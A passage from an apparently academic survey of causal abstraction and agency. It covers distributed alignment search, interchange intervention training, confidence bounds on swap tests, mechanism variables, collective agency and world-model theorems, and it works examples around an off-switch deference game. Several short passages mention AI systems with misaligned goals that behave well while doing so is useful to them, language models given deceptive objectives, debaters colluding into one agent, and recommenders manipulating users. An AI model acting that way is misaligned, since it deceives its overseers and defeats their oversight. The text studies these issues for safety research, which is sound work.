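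For the same reason, one has to score the result on pairs not used in training. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does this, and chooses the size of the subspace by training separately with different sizes and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that manual search with a mask trained along with the rotation. A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions in the layer. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses interchange interventions to train a more flexible, non-linear map.

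### The original experiments

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on the pair task from the previous section. The network had three layers and received each object as a list of random numbers. After 1.92 million training examples, it answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in the training data.

They compared three high-level models that all solve the task. The first, the comparison circuit, computes both relations. The second has a variable only for the first relation and leaves the rest to the final step. The third has a variable only for the identity of the first object. For each model they generated 640,000 training swaps and 19,200 test swaps.

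Two baselines matched variables to whole neurons. One tried blocks of adjacent neurons and kept the best, and the other used the neuron matching closest to the rotation that DAS had learned. Guessing scores about 0.50 because half of the correct answers are "yes".

| High-level model | DAS | Block search | Closest neuron matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
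| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A researcher using only the neuron-based methods would have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two relations. But the block search covered only 32 hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every possible group would take about 600 million seconds (19 years), compared with 502 seconds for DAS.

The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with 8 coordinates for each relation, so the two variables took up the whole layer. With 1 coordinate each the score was 0.88, and with 2 it was 0.97. For the model with both relations, scores in the second layer were between 0.51 and 0.67, and scores in the third were near 0.50, as one would expect if the network had begun to combine the relations by then. The scores in the table are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and use the same pairs used to train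 the rotation. The paper's appendix also reports accuracy on unseen pairs.

Even with a perfect score, the subspace for the first relation might have stored the first two objects and left the comparison to later layers. To check, Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained another inside that subspace to look for the identity of the first object. The score was about 0.51, so the network appeared to store the relation without the objects.

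The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a perfect match with a high-level model that has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. But the subspace for entailment split almost perfectly, with a score of up to 0.98, into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The subspace that had seemed to store the entailment relation stored the two words, from which the network could work the relation out. Someone looking for a belief that p could make the same mistake with a subspace that stores only the evidence for p.

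Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. DAS could not raise IIA above chance when the layer was small, but IIA increased when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as confirmation that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That conclusion seems too strong for the large networks, where DAS found ways to steer a system that had learned nothing.

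### Training a network to have the structure

DAS keeps the network fixed and searches for the matching. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the matching fixed and changes the network. The researcher decides which neurons should hold V and trains the weights θ to reduce

Σ Loss(IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N_θ, b, s, Π(V)))

over pairs of inputs, usually alongside the ordinary training objective. Each swap joins two runs, so the weights that come before the swapped neurons receive two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run.

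If this loss is 0 on all pairs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to V. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network can give the right output after every swap while its scores still differ from the ideal ones. For example, a single training step on one failed swap slightly changed the weights of the small network with an IIA of 81.25%, moving the main ones from 0.45 to about 0.50 and from 0.50 to about 0.55. The network then passed all 32 tests and still gave correct ordinary answers, but the loss remained above 0.

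A larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a grid, with the top-left digit as a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The high-level model has one variable for each digit and a rule for choosing among them. Geiger and colleagues also tested interchange intervention training on following commands in a grid world and on judging how two sentences relate. They compared it with data augmentation, which adds examples derived from the causal model, and with multi-task training, which trains the network to predict the model's variables. They report that interchange intervention training had the best results in every experiment, in both generalising to unfamiliar combinations and matching the causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks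 Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applied the method to forecasting blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes.

In the off-switch game, we could use the pair from the worked test as a training example with the label "act". Network D would get a large loss for deferring, and gradient descent would make its score for acting increase with h₁. After enough such pairs, it should choose as the agent does, with h₁ as its belief. Such training is an attractive way to satisfy a theorem's premises if we are free to train the network. If we want to describe an existing network, however, training replaces it with a different one. The method also depends on having the right agent model. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, points out that in both testing and training, the researcher supplies the high-level structure that the method tests or imposes.

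### What a finite number of swaps shows

An exact claim covers every swap in its set, so a single clear failure refutes it, but only for the matching tested. In the mixed version of network A, every swap of whole neurons failed even though the right rotation existed. A low score from DAS is even weaker evidence, because gradient descent can stop at a poor rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that the starting point affected the result, so they ran each search three times.

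Passing random swap tests can only put an upper limit on how often a description fails. If the network fails a fraction f of the swaps in some distribution, the probability that it passes n random swaps in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. This is below 5% when f is greater than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So if the network passes all n swaps, the failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is 1% after 300 passes and 0.3% after 1,000, and it never reaches 0.

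The calculation assumes that the swaps are independent and that nobody used them to choose the matching. If DAS has fitted a rotation to 640,000 pairs, a perfect score on those pairs doesn't count as 640,000 passes. An experimenter who adjusts the matching after a failure also needs new pairs to test it on.

Scores below 100% need a different confidence interval. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA and similar scores as estimates of an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. For any score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate from n swaps within √(log(2/δ)/2n) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points either way, so a difference of 2 points between two candidate descriptions could easily be noise. The interval is valid only if the experimenter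 fixes n in advance. An experimenter who stops when the score looks good needs a wider interval, and Asiaee's simplest correction increases the margin after 1,000 swaps to about 9.5 points.

None of these bounds carries over to another distribution. Asiaee gives the example of a test that swaps each high-level variable with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.1 tests mild changes and 0.5 tests much more severe ones, so the two scores support different claims.

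Suppose an experimenter treats the whole layer of network C as the belief. Each swap gives the base run the source's decision, which is wrong only when the source's belief with the base run's cost would lead to a different decision. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this error is 0.2 times the difference between the two costs.

| Costs in the test | IIA of network C |
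|---|---|
| Always 1 | 100% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 93% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 5 | 67% |

If costs were always 1, network C would pass a million swaps and the 3/n bound would be correct, even though C has no belief for a swap to move, as the worked test with costs of 1 and 0.2 shows. An experimenter who suspects such a weakness can more often sample the swaps that might expose it. Asiaee's method allows this without changing the claim by weighting each result by the swap's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

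## Agents written as causal models

The swap tests on networks A, C and D used a high-level model with variables for the agent's belief, cost and choice. Researchers who study incentives and games often use causal models with variables for the agent's surroundings, decisions and payoffs, and a single variable for its whole policy, but none for its beliefs. The two kinds of model lead to different tests, and a network can pass one and fail the other.

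### Influence diagrams and mechanism variables

An influence diagram is a causal model of a decision problem with some of the functions missing. It has chance variables for facts about the world, decision variables for an agent's choices and utility variables for its payoffs. An arrow from X to a chance or utility variable means that X directly affects it, and an arrow from X to a decision means that the agent sees X before choosing. Every chance and utility variable has a function or probability distribution that determines its value, but a decision doesn't. The agent supplies a decision rule, which gives the probability of each option for each observation it might make. Its decision rules together make up its policy.

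In the off-switch game, the robot's evidence, summarised by p, is a chance variable with an arrow into the robot's decision. The payoff depends on that decision, the human's response and whether the act is good. Once we specify a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and we can use it to compute the policy's expected utility.

The diagram still leaves out how the agent arrives at its policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds this by giving each variable a parent, called a mechanism variable, that represents the rule that sets the variable's value. The mechanism variable of the human's response holds her error rate, and that of the robot's decision holds its policy. Arrows can also run between mechanism variables, and an arrow from the human's error rate to the robot's policy means that the robot would choose a different policy if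 she erred more often.

In the off-switch game, if asking the human reduces the payoff by c and the human errs with probability e, the expected payoff of deferring is 10(p − e) − c. When e + c/10 is less than 0.5, the best policy is to switch off if p is below e + c/10, act if p is above 1 − e − c/10, and defer in between. With c = 1, the robot should defer when p is between 0.1 and 0.9 if the human never errs, and between 0.3 and 0.7 if e is 0.2.

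Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions that come before the agent chooses its policy from those that come after. Suppose p is 0.8, c is 1, and the human's error rate rises from 0 to 0.2. If the rise comes after the robot has chosen its policy, the robot still defers, which is now worth only 5. If it comes before and the robot knows about it, the robot acts, which is worth 6. An intervention can also replace the agent's way of choosing a policy, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains. For example, it might turn a robot that maximises utility into one that always defers.

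### Agents as systems that adapt

Mechanism variables make it possible to define an agent by how its policy responds to change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change if the pipe were wider.

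Under an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, a system is an agent if an objective allows a short description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent. The definition also works poorly for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description is already too short for an objective to shorten.

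"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.3. Left becomes the better choice if the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, or if the cheese probabilities stay the same but the ice reverses three moves out of four. A mouse that wants the cheese and learns of either change will change its policy.

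An intervention on a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn of it and adapt. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, changes a single trial after learning has finished, so the mouse's policy does not adapt to it.

The mouse's policy responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse's position matters only as a means of reaching the cheese. The experimenter can detect this by cutting the link between the mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese, after which the policy stops responding to changes in the ice. The policy's response to changes in the payoff doesn't depend on anything further downstream, and disappears only if the mouse's choice stops affecting its position. Kenton and colleagues describe the arrow from the payoff's mechanism to the policy as terminal. In their procedure, a variable is a utility if its mechanism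 has an outgoing terminal arrow, and a decision if its mechanism has an incoming one.

They prove that this procedure recovers the correct influence diagram, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent, under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent in the system chooses the best policy in every situation, however the experimenter changes the mechanisms. The experimenter must also be able to set each mechanism to any function. The theorem therefore guarantees that the procedure finds the agents in a system that already consists of ideal agents and passive mechanisms. It can't establish that a trained network is an ideal agent, which an applicability claim needs as a premise.

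The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's model, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility. It also matters whether the model includes the process that produced the system. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that starts to cool the room instead of warming it. The thermostat controlling it behaves as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) generally isn't an agent once its weights are frozen, but the system that includes the training process is.

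Mechanism variables can also overturn a safety conclusion drawn from a theorem. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that, in a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the agent's utility. One proposed application was a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. No such path runs through the user's opinions, so the system seems to have no reason to manipulate them.

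Kenton and colleagues found that whether the recommender adapts to its influence on people depends on where the user model comes from. If the designers fit the model to past user data, a change in how recommendations sway people also changes the predicted clicks, and hence the recommender's policy. The recommender then adapts to its influence although the diagram contains no such path. They conclude that the path criterion is reliable only when no mechanism except a decision's depends on other mechanisms.

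### When anything counts as an agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from a causal model with mechanism variables and define what it takes for one of these variables to be an agent. A context x is a setting of all the other mechanism variables, and F(x) is the policy that the system actually adopts in that context. Their definitions, slightly simplified, are:

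- A utility function U assigns a number to every setting of the ordinary variables.
- A rationality relation R gives, for every context x, the set R(x) of policies that an agent with utility U might adopt.
- Under best response, R(x) contains exactly the policies that maximise the average of U in context x.
- A mechanism variable is an agent relative to R and U if F(x) belongs to R(x) for every context x.
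- The agent is non-trivial if its behaviour, given the same observations, differs between at least two contexts.

U is a function here rather than a variable in the diagram because several agents may care about the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of one agent who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another who wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility were a variable, the two would be linked logically rather than causally, and intervening on only one would make no sense.

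A system is an agent only relative to a utility function, and some utility functions make it uninformative to call a system an agent. If U is constant, every policy has the same expected utility, so every policy is a best response and every mechanism variable is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that a constant utility makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones. A utility function can also fit a system too closely. Network D defers whenever p exceeds 0.1 and otherwise switches off, so it is a best responder to a utility that assigns 1 to following exactly that rule and 0 to anything else. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from behaviour, have long known that many different functions fit the same behaviour.

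The non-triviality requirement excludes D, because D's policy is the same in every context. But it doesn't exclude a system that changes its policy for no good reason. For example, a robot might always act when the human never errs and always defer when she presses the switch at random. Its policy varies with the context, and each of its policies is optimal under a constant utility function, so it is a non-trivial agent under the definition as worded. A claim that a system is an agent is therefore informative only if the utility function rules out some policies that the system could have adopted.

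### Two components that form one agent

Several low-level components may behave like a single agent. To define when they do, Jørgensen and colleagues extend constructive abstraction to models with mechanism variables. As before, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and a map that translates their values. The mechanism variables of that group now correspond to the high-level variable's mechanism, and a second map, ω, translates settings of one into settings of the other. The high-level model is a mechanised abstraction if

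P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

for every low-level setting y that ω can translate. V stands for the ordinary low-level variables, V* for the high-level ones, and τ for the translation of values. On the left, we set some low-level mechanisms to y, let the others respond, and translate the resulting distribution over outcomes. On the right, we make the translated change in the high-level model. The equation must also hold when we change nothing. If a game has several equilibria, each side is a set of distributions, and the two sets must match. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the high-level mechanisms is the translation of some low-level setting.

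Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each available action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. If R is the actual reward and Y is the prediction for the chosen action, the actor's utility is Y and the critic's is −(R − Y)². Neither utility is the reward itself, and the critic does just as well by accurately predicting a low reward as a high one.

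When applied to either the actor or the critic, the path criterion from *Agent Incentives* identifies no incentive to influence the state of the world, although the system as a whole intuitively pursues reward. The action affects the state, which determines the reward, but the actor's payoff depends only on the critic's prediction. The critic's decision also affects its own payoff only through the prediction. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a simpler diagram, with a single agent and no critic, describes the system better. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this diagram is a valid abstraction.

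Their formal model has two actions and two states. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's prediction for action a is

q_a = (1 − s_a)r₀ + s_a r₁

and the actor chooses action 1 if q₁ is at least q₀. In the high-level model, a single agent compares the expected rewards of the two actions, which are the same two numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.8. The predictions are 0.24 and 0.73, and both models choose action 1. If we exchange the reward probabilities, so that state 0 becomes the rewarding one, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.17, and both models switch to action 0.

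The two models agree for every setting of these probabilities, and the single agent is a best responder whose utility is the reward. In its diagram, the path from action to reward runs through the state, so the criterion now identifies the incentive one would expect.

The high-level model contains nothing that corresponds to the critic, so the abstraction doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If an experimenter sets the predictions to 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, the actor chooses action 0 even when it is the worse option. The formal model also assumes that the critic predicts both actions correctly, which the critic's payoff doesn't require. With the original probabilities, suppose the critic predicts 0.24 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1. The actor chooses action 0, and since the prediction for that action is correct, changing either prediction wouldn't raise the critic's payoff.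 Both components are best responders, but together they earn 0.24, while the single agent would choose action 1 and earn 0.73.

Two agents that share a goal can't always be modeled as one. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice, so the single-agent model lacks this equilibrium and fails as an abstraction. It succeeds if each player assumes the other will respond in the best way, because both then choose 1. By contrast, the procedure of Kenton and colleagues wrongly merges a human and a robot with a shared utility into one agent, an error they acknowledge and trace to a violated assumption.

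### When no agent can emerge

Some safety arguments need the opposite conclusion. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that its guarantees could fail if the debaters effectively formed one agent with another goal. Their Proposition 16 is a first step towards ruling this out. It concerns a variable S* in a high-level model that is a strong mechanised abstraction of some low-level model, and it makes two further assumptions:

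- The low-level mechanisms that correspond to S* are independent, which means that they stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The value map for the parents of S*, the variables that directly affect it, never merges two different low-level values into one.

Under these conditions, S* is not a non-trivial agent. To prove this, we take any two high-level contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, each context results from some low-level intervention. The low-level mechanisms behind S* are the same in both cases, so they give the same output probabilities for the same inputs. The value map keeps every distinction between inputs, so this remains true after translation to high-level values. By the equation for mechanised abstraction, S* therefore responds to its parents in the same way in both contexts, so its policy never changes.

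The condition on merging matters because a coarse description can make a fixed policy look adaptive. Suppose we freeze network A's weights, hold c at 1, and use a high-level model that merges p = 0.6 and p = 0.95 into the single value "probably good". A defers at 0.6 and acts at 0.95. If the world changes so that the share of "probably good" cases with p = 0.95 rises from 10% to 90%, the share in which A acts rises equally, so its high-level policy changes even though its weights are frozen.

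The proposition doesn't cover the actor-critic system because the actor's choice depends on the critic's predictions, which change when the state and reward probabilities change.

### Countries as agents

Real groups rarely match an ideal agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely an agent model predicts a group's behaviour. Their simulation has 1,000 citizens in 5 countries. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Each country sets its pollution by vote, and the low-level outcome is an equilibrium among all the citizens. The interventions lower individual citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might.

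The high-level model replaces the citizens with 5 agents, one for each country, whose utilities have the same form with parameters A, B and D. Setting the derivative of a country's utility to 0 gives its best response:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

Only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. Jørgensen and colleagues tested three voting rules, and for two of them estimated D/B from interventions on other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into new values of A/B, and tested the model on 500 more. The baseline always predicts the outcome that occurs without intervention.

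Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Error of the agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
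| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the countries. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result follows partly from the set-up, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form of a country's utility. The high-level model is therefore an exact abstraction, and the remaining error comes from the learned translation. The median voting result is more informative, because the set-up doesn't guarantee that the median voter's choices will look like those of a single agent with a utility of this form.

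Jørgensen and colleagues take the random dictator result to show that a translation for that rule is hard to learn. The draw of the dictator isn't part of the intervention, so no translation based on the intervention alone could predict the outcome of a particular draw. Each dictator still maximises a utility function, but the country has no single utility function across draws.

### Behaviour and internal states

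Jørgensen and colleagues call their approach behavioural because a group counts as an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does. Kenton and colleagues propose a test that is behavioural in the same sense. The claim that an agent model applies to a network can be behavioural in this way, or it can mean that activations inside a single forward pass play the roles of belief, value and choice. Causal abstraction can express both claims, but with different high-level models.

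For the off-switch agent, the behavioural model includes the human's error rate e, the cost c and the policy. Its central function computes the two thresholds, e + c/10 and 1 − e − c/10. The internal model has variables for p, c, the values of the three options, and the choice of the largest. It assumes e is 0 and needs no variable for the policy because its functions together are the policy.

Testing the behavioural model means changing e or c and letting the system adapt. For a trained network, this may require retraining in the changed environment. A language model may also adapt in context, without new weights, if the prompt describes the change. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about people, who can simply be told about a change. Testing the internal model means swapping activations between runs while keeping the weights fixed, so the intervention happens after training has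 determined the policy.

The networks from the previous section show how the results can differ. The first two columns are tests of behaviour and the last is a test of internal states, using the same pair of inputs as before.

| | Cost in the input rises from 1 to 3 | Human's error rate rises from 0 to 0.2, weights frozen | Base run with the source's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Defers over a narrower range of p | Defers over a narrower range of p, if aware of the change | Acts |
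| Network A | Defers over a narrower range of p | No change | Acts |
| Network C | Defers over a narrower range of p | No change | Defers |
| Network D | No change | No change | Defers |

Networks A and C adapt to the cost because it is one of their inputs. If we treat the cost as part of the environment and the input as their source of information about it, both respond as an agent would, although C has no belief to swap. Neither responds to the human's error rate, because it is not an input. Retraining any of these networks at an error rate of 0.2 should move its thresholds to about 0.3 and 0.7, if training finds the best policy. But the training process would then have done the adapting, and the retrained network could be another one like C.

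Many theorems support the behavioural reading because they compare policies only by their results. A proof that every optimal policy has some property applies to any system with an optimal policy, however the system computes its choices. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes its analysis of incentives as independent of the agent's architecture, so long as the agent is capable enough at attaining utility. Behavioural tests also work on systems whose internals researchers cannot inspect, such as a country or a model available only through a company's interface.

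They support predictions only for the kinds of change that someone has tried. Network C matches the agent at costs below 5, but at a cost of 6 with p = 0.45, it acts even though acting is worth −1 and switching off is worth 0. Network A switches off because it computes the values of the options. A swap test at low costs would have revealed this difference before anyone raised the cost.

This makes the internal reading attractive when nobody can safely create the dangerous circumstances. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned internal goals might behave well while doing so is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of a language model agent's activations, and reports that the probes recover the agent's position, its goal's location and plans several steps long.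 But probes can find information that a network doesn't use, as in network D, so showing that these plans guide the agent's actions would require swaps. Later sections cover experiments on planning in trained networks.

Even a successful swap does not show where an objective comes from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and requires causal evidence that this objective organises the behaviour. A language model given a deceptive objective would behave the same way whether or not it had an objective of its own, and the paper reports that none of its experiments could distinguish the two cases. An activation swap might identify the internal state that serves as the objective, but a state that merely carries an instruction from the prompt could pass the same test. Network A's cost, for example,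 is an input but still has its full effect on the decision.

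## From a description of the network to the theorem's conclusion

Suppose a network has passed every swap test for the off-switch agent's belief and cost. Those tests concern activations, while the off-switch theorem concerns agents. To conclude that the theorem holds for the network, we need five premises:

1. The theorem holds for every causal model in some class C.
2. The high-level model H belongs to C.
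3. H is a causal abstraction of the network N over a stated set I of interventions.
4. The theorem's conclusion concerns only variables that H contains, and only interventions on H that are translations of interventions in I.
5. The situations we care about correspond to interventions in I.

### The derivation

Let Q be the property that the theorem guarantees, such as "the agent defers". Premises 1 and 2 give Q(Run(H_j)) for every intervention j that the theorem covers. By premise 4, each j of interest is ω(i), the translation of some intervention i in I. Premise 3 is the abstraction equation:

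τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Both sides are the same high-level state, so whatever holds of the right side also holds of the left:

Q(τ(Run(N_i)))

This is a statement about the network's state after intervention i, translated into the high-level model's terms. By premise 5, these interventions include the case we care about. An ordinary run counts as an intervention because it fixes the network's inputs.

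The off-switch theorem implies that when asking is free (c = 0), an agent whose belief p lies strictly between 0 and 1 defers. In network A, τ divides h₁ by 10 to get p and copies h₂ to get c, so holding h₁ at 3 and h₂ at 0 translates to p = 0.3 and c = 0. The agent defers at these values, so the network must too. Its scores are −4 for acting, 3 for deferring and 0 for switching off.

The theorem adds nothing here, because anyone can compute the scores. The same is true whenever we know all of H and can run it on every case of interest. A theorem helps when there are too many cases to run or part of H is unknown. Suppose swaps show that a network compares its options using some degree of belief, but nobody knows how it forms that belief from the evidence. The result about free deferral still applies, because it holds for every belief strictly between 0 and 1.

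Some conclusions compare two runs, such as the conclusion that raising the cost of asking never makes an agent start to defer. To transfer such a conclusion to the network, we apply the equation once to each run, so both runs must be in I.

### Who can check each premise

| Premise | How to check it | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The theorem holds | Read the proof or formalise it | Mathematicians, or a proof-checking program |
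| 2. H is in the class | Compare H's functions with the theorem's definitions | Anyone who understands the theorem, since H is small |
| 3. H describes the network | Interchange interventions | Experimenters who can read and change activations |
| 4. The mapping covers the conclusion | Compare the theorem's wording with the list of mapped variables | A theorist and an experimenter together |
| 5. The situations fall within I | Compare the conditions of use with the tested set | Whoever decides where the network runs |

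The next four sections cover how premise 3 can fail. Premise 2 can be too easy to satisfy, since everything counts as an agent if the utility is constant. Premise 5 is the one that laboratory work can't settle, because the situations it covers arise later. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour, that most tasks have no sharp boundary, and that we often want to predict what a system will do after further learning. Further training produces a different low-level model, so someone has to check premise 3 again.

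There is some evidence that a good description also helps outside the tested set. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located causal variables in language models using only linear mappings. These variables helped predict whether a model would answer variants of a task correctly, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency is changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Roughly, models succeeded when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already had. This supports extending a claim to closely related inputs, but gives little reason to extend it to very different ones.

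### Theorems that assume only behaviour

Some theorems infer from how well an agent performs that it must have a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers many things, from video generators to learned simulators. In these theorems, it means an approximation of the probabilities or causal relations that govern the agent's environment.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes some of its environment's variables and makes one decision. The decision doesn't affect the environment, but the agent's payoff depends on both. They then change the environment by local interventions. Each applies a fixed function to one variable regardless of the others, for instance by setting it to a value, shifting it by a constant or flipping yes to no. A mixture applies one of several local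 interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies and chooses a policy for it.

Their first theorem is that the optimal policies under all these mixtures determine every causal relation and probability among the variables that influence the payoff. It holds for almost all decision problems in which the best policy depends on the environment, and the exceptions require finely tuned numbers. The second theorem allows the agent some regret, which is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one. If the regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate causal model. This model may omit weak causal relations, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The third theorem is the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

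The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. For example, suppose a robot has no human to ask and must either act or switch off. The act is worth 10 if it is good and −10 otherwise, and it is good with an unknown probability g. With probability q, we intervene to make the act good. The overall probability that it is good is then q + (1 − q)g, and an optimal robot starts to act when this reaches 0.5. If the robot starts to act at q = 0.375, g must be 0.2. With the same g, a robot with a regret of up to 1 could start anywhere between about q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so the same calculation would give a g between 0.11 and 0.27.

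Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy alone then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

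√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it is optimal only for goals it must reach in its next step.

To recover P, one gives the agent a series of bets. In each bet, the agent has to try an action n times from some state, and its first move commits it to predicting that a certain next state will follow either at most k times or more than k times. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula for turning these choices into an estimate of P. If P is 0.3 and n is 100, an optimal agent bets on "more than k" for the 30 values of k from 0 to 29, and on "at most k" for larger k. The estimate is (30 − 0.5)/100 = 0.295.

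Richens and colleagues tested a recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered probabilities. These were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent mastered deeper goals. Nayebi proves a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret and allows the policy to be random. He also extends the approach to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that their memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem in similar directions. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* does too, assuming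 that an experimenter can reset the environment to probe the agent repeatedly.

A bound on regret only forces an agent to make distinctions that matter to its score. If one bet wins with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, an agent with at most 5% regret takes the worse bet at most 5.6% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, always taking the worse bet gives a regret of only 3.9%, so the same bound allows it. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states if none of its goals depends on the difference.

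### Whether these theorems need causal abstraction

The procedures that recover a world model use only the policy, so they don't need access to activations. H can be the policy itself, with the inputs connected directly to the output. Premise 3 is then trivial, and the main difficulty is establishing premise 2, that the policy has low regret.

Checking that claim can take a lot of testing. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, which they list as a limitation. The theorem about goals requires less than its wording implies, because its proof uses only the bets. Nayebi gives their number as on the order of n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a depth n of 100 in the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 200,000 goals.

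These theorems establish that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment. This implies little about what happens inside the network, as network C shows. Suppose we give C an input with p = 0.6 and raise the cost from 0 to 5. C defers until the cost passes 4 and then acts, so an observer who knows the payoffs can work out that p = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The same method works for every p between 0 and 1, so C's choices across many costs reveal p exactly, although C stores no belief that a swap could change.

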